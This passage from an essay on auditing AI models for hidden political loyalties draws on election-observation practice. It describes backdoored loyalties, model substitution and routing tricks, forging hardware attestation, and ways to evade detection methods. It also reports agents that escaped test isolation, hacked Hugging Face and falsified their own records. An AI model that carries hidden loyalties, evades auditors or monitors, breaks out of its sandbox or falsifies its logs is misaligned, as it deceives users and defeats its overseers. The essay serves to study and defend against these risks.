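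The record would become more useful if new information emerged later. Suppose an employee revealed, two years after an audit, that the developer had trained the model to favour a businessman nobody had suspected. The parties could search the old transcripts for his name, his companies and the laws he wanted changed, and might find a pattern that the graders had no reason to look for. Auditors should keep the transcripts for at least as long as anyone uses the model or its successors.

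## Checking that the inspected software is the software in use

A signed audit record helps the public only if the auditors tested the model people are using. Elections have the same problem when computers record the votes, because a party could inspect a legitimate program in July and voters could get a different one in October. Brazil has a long official procedure for preventing this, and political parties can take part at nearly every stage.

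### Brazil's sealed software

Brazilians vote on electronic machines that produce no paper ballot. The Superior Electoral Court (TSE) writes the software, runs the elections and judges disputes about them. Its *Resolução nº 23.673* (2021) gives the same inspection rights to parties and to bodies such as the Federal Police, Congress, the bar association and accredited universities. The armed forces were on the list in 2022, but the TSE removed them in 2023 because it considered software analysis outside their constitutional role, according to ContilNet Notícias' *TSE rebate mensagem sobre acesso militar ao código das urnas* (2026).

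Inspectors can read the source code from twelve months before the first round of voting. They work in a room at the TSE with no internet connection and must sign the kind of confidentiality agreement that the OSCE tells its missions to refuse. They can run commercially available programs that search the code for faults, but can't print or copy the results. The room may hold several versions of the software, so inspectors can concentrate on what the programmers changed.

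The TSE also holds a public security test, in which approved outsiders read the code and attack the system. The test for the 2026 election began on 1 December 2025, according to the TSE's election calendar (TSE, 2026). Testers return the following May to check whether the programmers have fixed the problems found in the test. Itabira Online reported that teams from the Federal Police and a federal university made these checks at the TSE's headquarters after the 2023 test.

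At least 20 days before the election, the TSE holds a ceremony that lasts three days or more. Its staff compile the source code into a program that the machines can run, and inspectors can check that the program matches the code they read. Staff then compute a hash of every file. The court's president digitally signs the list of hashes, party representatives can add their own signatures, and the TSE publishes the list on its website. The court keeps the files on non-rewritable discs in a signed envelope in its safe. Parties then have five days to challenge the software.

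A party can also write its own program for checking the hashes, so it doesn't have to rely on the TSE's. It must submit the code for approval 90 days before the election.

Under its own rules, the TSE can change sealed software if it announces the change, lets the parties inspect it and repeats the signing. In an emergency it can do this even on election day, with whichever inspectors are at its headquarters. The court's president was therefore not quite right to declare, when the 2026 ceremony ended on 4 September, that nobody could alter the systems any more (Nunes Marques (2026), in *Encerramento da Cerimônia de Assinatura Digital e Lacração dos Sistemas Eleitorais*). Allowing changes is sensible because somebody may discover a serious bug late, but a party that wants to be sure about the software has to keep someone available until the polls open.

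### Testing machines on election day

The hashes are useful only if somebody compares them with the software on the machines. When officials load the software, parties and other inspectors can randomly select up to 6 percent of the machines in each electoral zone and check them.

The day before the vote, each inspecting body present chooses a polling station, and officials draw lots for the rest. They test between 23 and 43 machines in each state, depending on the state's size. At three to ten of these stations, officials check the hashes and signatures just before voting starts. They remove and replace the machines at the other stations, then run what the TSE calls an integrity test on the removed machines. Party representatives fill in paper test ballots, enough for 83 to 95 percent of the station's voters under the TSE (2026) rules for this election. During voting hours, staff type these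 votes into the machine in front of cameras, then compare its total with the paper ballots.

Brazil has 26 states and a federal district, so there are at least 540 integrity tests. If 1 percent of machines miscounted, and these were spread evenly over the country, the tests would have an over 99 percent chance of catching at least one. But every machine runs the same program, so a fault hidden in the software would probably be in all of them. The number of tests would then matter less than whether any of them triggered the fault, since a malicious program might count correctly unless it detected ordinary voting.

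In some tests, voters who have just voted can volunteer to unlock a test machine with their fingerprints, which makes the test harder for the machine to distinguish from a real vote. AI auditors have the same reason to draw their tests from real conversations.

After the polls close, each machine prints a slip with its totals. *Saiba como funciona a votação eletrônica*, a guide from the regional election court TRE-MT, explains that officials post copies in public and give them to the inspectors. A party can use the slips to catch figures changed later, as Venezuela's opposition did with its tally sheets. But the program that counts the votes also prints the slip, so if it miscounts, the slip will be wrong too.

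### Parties that stay away

Parties have made little use of the early access. The TSE used to open the code for inspection six months before an election. For the 2022 election, it extended this to a year while President Jair Bolsonaro was attacking the voting machines, and it opened the code on 4 October 2021. *Inspeção antecipada de urnas eletrônicas é ignorada por partidos e Ministério Público*, in Jornal do Tocantins, reported that no party had yet inspected it.

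The TSE opened the code for the 2026 elections in October 2025. União Brasil was the first party to inspect it, more than seven months later, on 25 May, according to Correio Braziliense's *CNMP faz primeira inspeção nos códigos-fonte das urnas eletrônicas no TSE* (2026). Although Nunes Marques had asked every party leader to do more, União Brasil was still the only party in the list of inspectors that Jovem Pan's *CGU termina análise dos códigos-fonte dos sistemas eleitorais para 2026* (2026) gave on 21 August. That list may be incomplete.

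The bodies that did come made short visits. The federal comptroller's office, for example, finished in two days. Its technicians could learn how the system worked in that time, but they would be unlikely to find a fault that a skilled programmer had hidden. The visits may still deter a programmer who can't know in advance which bodies will come or how good their experts will be. But a right to inspect AI models would probably go unused too, unless somebody paid for the experts and made the parties commit to a schedule.

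### The Liberal Party's challenge

On 22 November 2022, three weeks after Bolsonaro narrowly lost the presidential runoff to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, his Liberal Party asked Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) to throw out the runoff votes from 279,383 machines, nearly 60 percent of the total (Melo, 2022, *Brazil electoral court upholds BRL 22.9 mi fine on Liberal Party*). The party complained that older models did not record their individual identification numbers in their internal logs. It calculated that Bolsonaro would have 51 percent of the remaining votes. *Brazil election agency rejects Bolsonaro push to void votes* (The Week, 2022) points out that the party did not explain how the missing numbers could have affected anyone's vote.

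Alexandre de Moraes, then the court's president, gave the party 24 hours to extend its challenge to the first round, which had used the same machines. The Liberal Party had won more seats than any other party in both houses of Congress that day (Los Angeles Times' *Brazil’s election authority rejects Bolsonaro allies’ bid to annul votes* (2022)). The party asked to limit the investigation to the runoff, and Moraes rejected the case the next day.

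Moraes (2022), in *Petição Cível nº 0601958-94.2022.6.00.0000*, relied on the TSE technical staff's explanation that each log contains another code that investigators can use to find the machine, and that each machine signs its results with its own secret key. The party had also noticed that the candidates' vote shares differed between old and new machines. The staff replied that officials had sent most of the new machines to particular municipalities, and that people vote differently in different places.

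Moraes fined the party's coalition about 23 million reais ($4.3 million), which was 2 percent of the cost of replacing every machine it had challenged. He also froze the coalition parties' public funding until they paid. The full court upheld the fine unanimously in December.

The rejection seems right. A missing label on a log isn't evidence of a changed vote, and the party was much less keen to question the machines that had elected its own members of Congress. The TSE's role is less comfortable, because it had written the software, provided the technical evidence and judged the case. In 2024 it began requiring anyone who challenges the machines to have a qualified professional vouch for substantial signs of a fault, and it repeated the threat of fines for reckless claims. A similar rule could discourage parties from making baseless accusations against an AI developer. But if the developer's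 own staff supplied the evidence used to decide which accusations were baseless, honest critics might keep quiet too.

The TSE could answer doubts about its computers only with more evidence from those computers, because there were no paper ballots to count.

### Why paper ballots matter

The Philippines gives parties a similar right to read the code, but its voters mark paper ballots, which machines scan. Republic Act 9369, passed in 2007, requires the election commission to open the source code of the system it chooses promptly to any interested party or group. The Supreme Court had to order the commission to give the code to a research group in September 2010, four months after the election the group had wanted to check. The law also requires officials to recount a random sample of precincts by hand, so even a party that never saw the code could learn from the recount whether the machines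 had counted correctly.

Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and John Wack, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, named this property "software independence" in 2006. A voting system is software-independent if an undetected fault in its software can't cause an undetectable change in the result. A scanner with malicious software might move votes between candidates, but it can't alter the marks on the paper, so a hand count would expose the change.

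Paper records help only if voters make or check them themselves, officials keep them safe, and somebody counts enough of them. Venezuela had paper slips, but the authorities cancelled the audit that would have used them. Brazil's system isn't software-independent. Its hashes and tests make a hidden fault less likely, but if one got through, there would be no separate record of the votes to reveal it. In August 2021, a constitutional amendment to add printed votes fell well short of the majority it needed in the Chamber of Deputies.

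Germany's Federal Constitutional Court went further in a ruling of 3 March 2009. About two million Germans had voted in the 2005 federal election on machines that stored their votes only electronically. The court held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting reliably and without specialist knowledge. Official tests of sample machines weren't enough, and neither was publishing the source code, because most people can't read it. The court let the election result stand because there was no evidence that the machines had malfunctioned. It did not rule out voting machines that produce a second record, such as a paper one, that people can check.

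Brazil's inspections would fail this test. So would any loyalty audit, because hardly anyone can interpret a model's weights. The standard may be too strict for AI. We let specialists certify aircraft and medicines, and the court's reasoning depended on the special role of elections, which give a government its legitimacy. A model that advises voters or legislators is somewhere between an aircraft and an election. Party inspectors would at least let ordinary citizens choose which experts to believe, even if citizens still couldn't understand the model's workings themselves. They don't have that choice when the developer appoints the only auditor.

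### Sealing an AI model

An AI audit could copy part of the Brazilian ceremony. The auditors, the developer and the parties would publish the hash of the weights from their joint record, and the developer's servers would compute it again whenever they loaded the model. A mismatch would show that someone had changed the weights.

Harmless changes would cause a mismatch too. Companies often compress a model by storing its weights less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run. Auditors would therefore need to test and record each version the developer planned to offer.

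Brazilian inspectors can also check that the program matches readable source code, but an AI model has no such code. The closest equivalent to compiling is training, and inspectors can't retrain a leading model to see whether they get the same weights, because training costs too much and may not give identical results. So if the audited model already had a hidden loyalty, the seal would only preserve the loyalty.

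The larger gap is that users never deal with the weights alone. The developer can change how the product behaves in several other ways:

| Change after the audit | Would the hash of the weights reveal it? | What auditors would also need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new system prompt | No | A hash of every prompt and a log of changes |
| A search tool that leaves out some sources | No | The tool's settings and a record of what it returned |
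| Further training | Yes, unless the developer stores the changes in a separate file | Hashes of any added files |
| Sending some questions to a different model | No | The routing rules and the hash of each model |

Routing between models is already normal. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT sent easy questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower model. A developer could use the same mechanism to send questions about one senator to a model that no auditor had seen.

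Search tools are harder to seal because the web changes every day. Auditors could freeze the tool's ranking rules, but they couldn't approve every page it might find.

### Grok's prompt at 3:15 in the morning

A change of this kind caused a political scandal in May 2025. Users of X who asked Grok about unrelated subjects such as a baseball player's salary got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa. Elon Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had often claimed that white people there were being persecuted.

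xAI explained the next day that someone had made an unauthorised modification to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it had got around the company's review process. xAI did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the answers around the clock.

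If xAI's explanation is right, the edit did not change the weights, so a hash of them would still have matched. Users noticed within hours because Grok raised the subject when nobody had asked. An instruction to be slightly gentler on one politician, and only when users asked about him, could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

xAI made an improvement by publishing its prompts. But a published prompt is useful evidence only if the servers are using it, and outsiders had to take the company's word for that.

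Brazil's rules for late changes suggest a better arrangement. Before each new prompt took effect, the developer would have to add its hash to a public log that nobody could edit afterwards, and give the text to the auditors. Developers change prompts too often for a three-day ceremony each time, but software could run matched controls after every change and alert the parties if the results changed. In the last weeks of a campaign, the developer could limit itself to urgent fixes and explain each one.

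### Finding out which model answers

Inspection depends on knowing what software is running on the developer's servers. Asking the model doesn't help, because models often give the wrong name for themselves, and a dishonest developer could train one to give any name.

An auditor who has a copy of the approved model can compare its answers with those from the public service. Because a model's answers vary, the auditor asks each question repeatedly and tests whether the two sets of answers could plausibly come from the same source. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin tried this on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's open Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released. That doesn't mean the companies were cheating, since compression or different settings can have the same effect.

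This method would easily miss a political substitution. If the replacement model differs only on questions about one senator, the auditor has to ask about that senator to see the difference. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, by Cai and colleagues (2025), found that tests based only on text also work poorly when a provider uses a compressed version of the model or substitutes another for only some requests. Tests that use the probability the model assigns to each word are more sensitive, but many services don't disclose these probabilities. A provider that recognises the auditor's questions can also send only those to the approved model.

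Secure hardware offers stronger evidence. Some processors can run a program in a protected area, compute a hash of the loaded program, and sign the hash with a key built into the chip. An outsider can check the signature without seeing the program. For *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype that ran standard benchmarks on a Llama 3.1 model inside such a protected area. The auditor's questions stayed hidden from the developer and the model's weights from the auditor, and the hardware certified which model had produced which score. Hiding the questions would also help prevent developers from recording them.

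The hardware that certifies the audit could also certify the service people use afterwards, which the audit's certificate doesn't cover. Apple has used this approach since 2024 for some AI requests from its phones. A phone sends a request only to a server that can prove its software appears in a public log. A government office could likewise refuse to use a model unless the server proved that the model's weights, system prompt and routing rules matched the audited versions.

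A server can produce a signed proof of which software it is running, but the developer being inspected may own the server and be able to forge the proof. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which they connected a device costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted the keys that sign these proofs. An attacker with the keys can forge a proof for software that isn't running. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a developer with its own data centre has. Party inspectors would therefore also have to check and seal the servers, much as Brazilian officials put physical seals on the voting machines.

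Cryptographic proofs can replace some of that trust. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang described a way to prove that a particular model computed an answer without revealing its weights. For a model with 13 billion weights, producing the proof took just under 15 minutes. That is far too slow for every conversation, but a developer could commit to a hash of its weights and let auditors demand proof for a few answers chosen at random afterwards, so that it wouldn't know in advance which ones it would have to prove.

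### No ballots to recount

Even if AI auditors could prove with certainty that the model in use is the one they inspected, they would be in about the same position as Brazil's inspectors, who know that the approved software is running but cannot check the outcome separately. AI models have no equivalent of the paper ballot, which records what the voter wanted independently of the machine that counts it. A transcript shows only what the model wrote, not what it would have written without a hidden loyalty.

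For an important decision, people can make a rough check of their own. A legislator's aide could list the policy options before asking the model, or put the same question to models from competing developers. If one model kept leaving out the option that hurt a particular company, the aide might notice without knowing anything about the model's weights. But the developers may have trained their models on much of the same text, so the models could share a bias. Listing the options first also duplicates work, so the aide will soon be tempted to skip that step.

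## Public reports and what follows from them

Most voters never watch a count, and few users of an AI model will ever read an audit transcript. They learn what the observers found from a public report or, more often, a headline about one. Election missions have spent decades working out what to put in these reports and when to release them, and have made some serious mistakes.

### From the first visit to the final report

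During ODIHR's needs assessment, a small team spends a few days talking to officials, parties, journalists and civic groups. If people trust the count but worry about campaign money, the team may recommend sending only a handful of experts. A limited mission adds long-term observers, and a full mission also observes voting systematically.

For a full mission, a core team of specialists in law, politics, the media and statistics opens an office in the capital several weeks before the vote. Long-term observers go out to the regions in pairs. Hundreds of short-term observers arrive a few days before the election, also in pairs, with each member from a different country. OSCE governments supply most of these observers, while ODIHR picks the core team.

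Long-term observers answer open questions in weekly reports about the campaign, the preparations and any complaints. Short-term observers fill in a checklist at each polling station. Bordewich and colleagues describe how missions have made the checklists more specific. Observers once had to say whether officials identified voters as the law required. On later forms, they recorded whether officials checked the voter's identity document and stamped the ballot, and whether the voter signed the list. Different observers are more likely to answer these specific questions in the same way, and the core team can see which step went wrong.

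Observers also record an overall rating on the checklist. ODIHR's scale ran from "very good" to "very bad", and the Carter Center's lowest grade was "not credible". Nobody has found a fully reliable way to decide how many small faults justify a bad rating for a polling station. An observer who has seen much worse elsewhere may also be lenient.

ODIHR and any parliamentary delegations that observed with it usually publish a joint preliminary statement the day after the election. By then ODIHR has weeks of reports from long-term observers but only a few hours of data on the count, and the courts may not have heard any complaints. ODIHR publishes its final report, with recommendations, some months later.

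The Carter Center works in much the same order, usually with fewer observers. It is freer to choose where it goes and when it speaks because it does not answer to a group of member states. After Venezuela's 2024 election, it announced within days that the vote was not democratic and published its full analysis the following year.

### Why missions avoid "free and fair"

Journalists still ask whether an election was "free and fair," but observer missions now try not to answer. The Declaration of Principles deliberately omits the phrase. The political scientists Jørgen Elklit and Palle Svensson pointed out in 1997 that it doesn't refer to any fixed standard. A single phrase also can't describe an election in which the count was honest but the press was not independent.

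Observation missions compare an election with promises the country has made. ODIHR starts from the Copenhagen Document and uses eight criteria, of which "free" and "fair" are only two. The Carter Center uses 21 obligations, each from an international treaty. The Organization of American States (OAS), which observes elections in the Americas, asks whether an election was inclusive, clean and competitive, and whether the winners took office. Bordewich and colleagues think these schemes differ mainly in how they arrange the criteria.

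A government can't easily dismiss a treaty it signed as a foreign standard. Written commitments also discourage observer missions from applying lower standards to countries with a poor record. The political scientist Thomas Carothers accused some missions of doing this in the 1990s.

But the commitments don't settle how much each failure matters. Missions avoid ranking failures in advance, since a breach of ballot secrecy may frighten voters in one country and bother few in another. They also consider whether the margin was small enough for a problem to have changed the winner. This is reasonable, but it means the final judgement still depends on the report's writers. A government can also find plenty of favourable sentences to quote in a long, balanced report.

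### Protest, violence and reform

International observers seriously questioned the legitimacy of four elections in the 1980s and 16 in 2000 alone. Some of the increase came because they were watching far more elections, but they had also become more willing to criticise.

In *Information and Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2014), Susan Hyde and Nikolay Marinov explain why public criticism from election observers might matter. Losing candidates nearly always have a reason to allege fraud, so their supporters can't tell from the allegation whether the election was stolen. They also don't know whether others will join them in protest. When a credible mission publishes a critical report, everyone gets the same information at once and can expect others to have it too. Hyde and Marinov found that protest was more likely after such reports, which gives leaders who expect it a reason not to cheat.

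Protests can turn violent. Ursula Daxecker studied African elections from 1997 to 2009 in *The Cost of Exposing Cheating* (2012) and found that fraudulent elections were more likely to lead to violence afterwards if international observers had been present. In *The Credibility Challenge* (2019), Inken von Borzyskowski reached a similar conclusion about public condemnation by observers, but also found that technical help with running elections tends to reduce violence.

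None of these researchers could assign reports at random. Missions condemn the worst elections, and people might have fought over those anyway. The researchers adjusted for differences between countries, but their evidence is still weaker than the evidence from random visits to polling stations. Even if the effect is real, that isn't enough reason for missions to keep quiet, because a reputation for keeping quiet would make their praise worthless. They can warn the parties before publishing and take more care over claims that could prompt street protests.

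In *Monitoring Democracy* (2012), Kelley found mixed evidence of longer-term improvement. Monitored elections tended to be better than others, but many governments ignored the same advice from one election to the next. Advice was more effective when the government also wanted something from abroad, such as membership of an international organisation, or when people at home were already pressing for the change.

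OSCE members promised in 1999 to follow up ODIHR's recommendations promptly. ODIHR now lists them by country in a public database and rates how far each government has carried them out, which makes it harder for a government to accept a report and then ignore it. Counting the recommendations carried out would be a poor measure of success, though, because a new form for poll workers would count as much as an independent election commission. Established democracies ignore recommendations too. ODIHR has repeatedly advised the United States to give residents of Washington, DC full representation in Congress, which they still lack.

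### Bolivia's late votes

Bolivia's election of 20 October 2019 shows what can happen when a mission makes a claim before it has the evidence. President Evo Morales needed 40 percent of the vote and a 10-point lead over Carlos Mesa to avoid a runoff. That evening the election authority stopped updating its fast, unofficial count when about 84 percent of the tally sheets were in and Morales led by just under 8 points. When updates resumed almost a day later, his lead was slightly over 10.

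The same night, the OAS mission expressed concern about a "drastic and hard-to-explain change in the trend of the preliminary results". Protests already under way grew. On 10 November the OAS released the first findings of an audit, which reported serious irregularities. Morales offered a new election, but the head of the armed forces suggested he resign, and he did that day. Within ten days, security forces under the interim government had killed about 20 people in operations against his supporters.

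Whether the change was hard to explain is partly a matter of arithmetic. If the remaining 16 percent of tally sheets covered a similar number of voters each, Morales had to win them by x points, where:

0.84 × 7.9 + 0.16 × x = 10

This gives x ≈ 21, compared with a lead of 8 in the first 84 percent of sheets. The difference is less suspicious than it looks, because those first sheets were not a random sample. Sheets from rural areas, where Morales was popular, tended to arrive late, so his lead had already been growing before the interruption. The Center for Economic and Policy Research, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, made this objection within weeks.

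Nicolás Idrobo, Dorothy Kronick and Francisco Rodríguez later examined the OAS's statistics in *Do Shifts in Late-Counted Votes Signal Fraud?* (2022). They could explain the late shift without fraud, and they found that an apparent jump near the end of the count came from the method of analysis. Kronick also defended the tally sheets that Venezuela's opposition published against Nicolás Maduro, so she does not always side with left-wing governments.

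The OAS replied that its case never depended on statistics alone. Its auditors had reported that data passed through a server outside the approved system, that some tally sheets carried forged signatures and that officials had lost or burned other records. Some economists also ran their own analyses and concluded there had been fraud. Idrobo and his coauthors claimed only that these statistics didn't show fraud, which leaves open whether there was any.

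This defence works better for the audit than for the statement of 21 October, because the mission had not yet done any of that forensic work. It had established only that the authority stopped publishing results at a critical moment without a convincing reason. It could have reported that, asked for the missing data and said that it did not yet know why the lead had grown. The OAS may not have changed the outcome, since many Bolivians were already angry that Morales was seeking a fourth term after losing a referendum on whether he could. His party won the new election in October 2020 with a different candidate and 55 percent of the vote, but that doesn't settle what happened in 2019.

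A mission can safely make a fast claim if it has planned for one. In Panama in 1989, Carter's mission denounced Noriega's false results the same week, and a quick count supported its claim. Bordewich and colleagues credit the denunciation with helping to turn international opinion against Noriega. A quick count uses a random sample, so it avoids the problem Bolivia had with areas that reported late.

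An AI auditor could repeat the OAS's mistake. Suppose a model treats one senator more favorably after an update, and the auditor announces a hidden loyalty. The cause might be a new search tool that happens to rank the senator's website highly. The auditor should publish the change and the matched controls that show it, but not attribute the change to a cause until somebody has examined the training data and the software.

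### METR's six days at OpenAI

The most detailed recent outside inquiry into an AI company's models followed a hacking incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, which were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test in isolation from one another, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from another non-profit, Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that some 700 had joined the attack.

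Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why, including one that OpenAI had added. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, whether its planned fixes were adequate, or how the behaviour had arisen in training, which would be the main question for a hidden loyalty. Before the investigation began, METR had called for outsiders to trace such misbehaviour to particular training runs and to judge the developer's remedies, according to The Decoder.

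The investigators could request data and question staff, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems or run the main model involved. They worked first with about 80 transcripts and later with about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how much was missing, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and they could find the authors of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the exercise on a larger scale and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

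OpenAI then invited METR back and supplied about 1,200 more, some of which overlapped with the first set. This time the investigators traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent. They also found that agents had falsified parts of their own records, which the investigators had missed before. If they had stopped after the first visit, they would have described the host's selection of the evidence, much like an election mission that visited only the polling stations on the government's list. Loyalty auditors could use the same random tracing to check a developer's training files against its training records.

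Before publication, OpenAI could remove any information that wasn't already public. It also commented on the drafts, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR's private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than a hundred times, but OpenAI allowed only thirty direct quotations in the public report. In return, METR could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important. It wrote that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, apart from what it had noted in the text. The two organisations published separate reports on the same day, and METR hadn't seen OpenAI's beforehand.

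METR wrote, with unusual frankness, that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected its decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. The Carter Center faces the same pressure whenever it hopes to be invited to observe another election.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators also relied heavily on one of OpenAI's own models, which had taken part in the attack. METR said it couldn't rule out that the model had misled them, which is another reason for loyalty auditors to bring their own models.

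### Who can hold back a report

Under the Declaration of Principles, a host government must let a mission publish its findings in full, however critical. AI companies have not accepted a comparable obligation. In October 2026, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. Anthropic then announced three tiers of access with different publication rights, and gave METR the highest. A week later, Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* described separate tests by METR and Redwood of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents.

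| Inquiry | What outsiders may publish | What the host or developer may remove | Can they say that something is missing? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Election mission under the Declaration | A full report | Nothing | Yes |
| METR on the Hugging Face attack | A detailed report | Any non-public information | Yes |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | A broad summary of a 61-page report | Sensitive information | No |
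| Anthropic's first tier | Only what Anthropic approves | Anything, in effect | Reuters reported no such right |
| Anthropic's second and third tiers | Findings, without approval | Confidential details | Yes, and they can dispute the cuts in public |

Auditors' right to say that something is missing affects how much a reader can conclude from a mild report. If auditors can't mention cuts, a short, reassuring summary might mean that they found little or that the company removed the worst findings.

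That right has limits too. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say so, and it listed which kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but readers still had to take its word for the conclusions. This may be acceptable in a dispute about how fast a company's research is going. It would be much less acceptable if METR had accused a model of serving a politician, because the politician's supporters would ask to see the evidence.

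Delaying a report is another way to control it, since a report about a candidate is of little use to voters if it comes out a week after the election. METR sent companies a draft of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* a week before publication, to notify them, not to ask for approval, and made small corrections. *Frontier AI Auditing* likewise recommends letting companies correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. A loyalty audit could use the same arrangement, with a publication date that the developer can't move.

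### Which promises to measure against

Auditors also need a counterpart to the Copenhagen Document, and the nearest is the document a developer publishes to describe how its models should behave. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should not steer users towards an agenda of their own. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should be even-handed on political subjects and refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. An auditor who found a model hiding a senator's scandals could cite the sentence it had violated.

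A developer, however, writes these documents alone and can change them at any time. The OSCE's members agreed to the Copenhagen Document together, so one government can't quietly rewrite it before an election. Auditors should therefore record the version in force when they began and report any later change that weakened the promise. A developer might also publish a specification too vague to break. Auditors would then need their own minimum standard, perhaps that no model may favour any person, party, company or state in a way that users and auditors don't know about. This is close to the definition Kwon and colleagues use, and parties could agree to it without agreeing on what political neutrality means.

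METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows the benefit of a written standard. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low that July, but thought the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself. Because Anthropic had written the threshold down, METR could disagree on one specific point without disputing the whole report. METR's uncertainty also suggests that the threshold wasn't precise enough to settle whether the models had crossed it.

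A loyalty report could similarly give separate findings on open political bias, the conditions suspected of activating a hidden loyalty, the training data, and whether the public was using the version the auditors had tested, instead of a single grade, which would have the same fault as the verdict "free and fair".

### Wording a clean result

The hardest finding to report is that the auditors found nothing, because they could truthfully write "We found no evidence of a hidden loyalty" after either a thorough audit or a cursory one. METR handled this well in its Hugging Face report. It wrote that it had not seen any sophisticated attempts by the agents to hide evidence, but that it wasn't confident its search would have caught them.

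Auditors can put a number on that confidence if they also test themselves on models with planted loyalties. Suppose they think, before starting, that there is a 5 percent chance that a model has a hidden loyalty. They find 9 of the 20 loyalties planted in practice models, or 45 percent, and never accuse an honest model. If they then find nothing in the real model, the chance that it has a loyalty is:

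(0.05 × 0.55) / (0.05 × 0.55 + 0.95) ≈ 0.028

The audit has reduced the chance of a hidden loyalty from 5 percent to 2.8 percent. If the auditors could find only 22 percent of loyalties, about the success rate on AuditBench's hardest models, the chance would fall only to 3.9 percent. Readers may disagree about the initial 5 percent, but if the report gives the detection rate, they can redo the calculation with their own figure. The true detection rate may be lower for a carefully hidden loyalty.

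A public statement might therefore read:

> Between 3 and 28 August, we tested the model identified by the hash below. We ran 30,000 tests in English on American politics and searched the training files the developer gave us. We did not find a hidden loyalty. In practice models, we found 9 of 20 planted loyalties. We did not test the model inside government software or in other languages, and we could not confirm that the training files were complete. This statement does not apply to later versions.

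The auditor's public statement should say that its findings lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, as *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends. The developer will want to put "independently audited" on its website, so the contract should require it to quote the whole statement or none of it. ODIHR can't stop governments from quoting its reports selectively, but an auditor can make the developer agree to this term before the audit begins.

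### How much to publish

If auditors find a loyalty, the public has a strong claim to know, because people may have relied on the model's advice about how to vote and officials may have used it to draft laws. But publishing the details could help wrongdoers. Someone who learned the exact activation condition could use it on any copy of the model still running, and someone who wanted to plant a loyalty in another model could study how the auditors found this one and train the new model to evade those methods.

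Software security has a similar problem. A researcher who finds a flaw commonly tells the company privately and publishes the details after a fixed period, often 90 days, whether or not the company has fixed it. This gives the company time to fix the flaw and a reason to do so before the deadline.

The arrangement needs changing for hidden loyalties because the developer may be responsible for them. If auditors told only the developer, it could destroy the training records or retire the model. Before telling the developer, auditors should preserve the evidence with people outside the company, such as the rival parties' representatives and a regulator. Ninety days is also far too long to wait in the middle of a campaign. Users could stop relying on a model within hours if they knew which versions were affected and which subjects to be careful about.

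The first public notice should probably name the model, the principal and the kind of help the model gave, and include enough matched answers for outsiders to judge the accusation. The exact activation condition could wait until the developer had withdrawn the affected versions. If the weights were public, nobody could withdraw every copy, so it might be better to publish the condition early to let users block it. Auditors could keep their most useful detection methods confidential for longer if other auditors could examine them. They could publish a hash of whatever they withheld.

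Naming the principal is the riskiest part of the notice. A politician might benefit from a loyalty without knowing about it, or a rival might plant a clumsy one so that auditors find it and blame the politician. The notice should say whom the model favoured and state plainly that this doesn't show who arranged it. Even with that caveat, an accusation in the last days of a campaign could do as much damage as the loyalty itself, so auditors should require more than one kind of evidence before making it. A suspicious pattern in the model's answers would be stronger evidence if auditors could also find the training examples that caused it.

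After a report is published, someone has to check that the developer has fixed the problems it describes. Reuters reported that, in the exercise on OpenAI's monitoring system, OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood had not verified this. A public list of recommendations like ODIHR's would help, with a date for each fix and the name of whoever confirmed it. To check that a hidden loyalty had been removed, the auditors would have to write new tests, since the developer would have read about the old ones.
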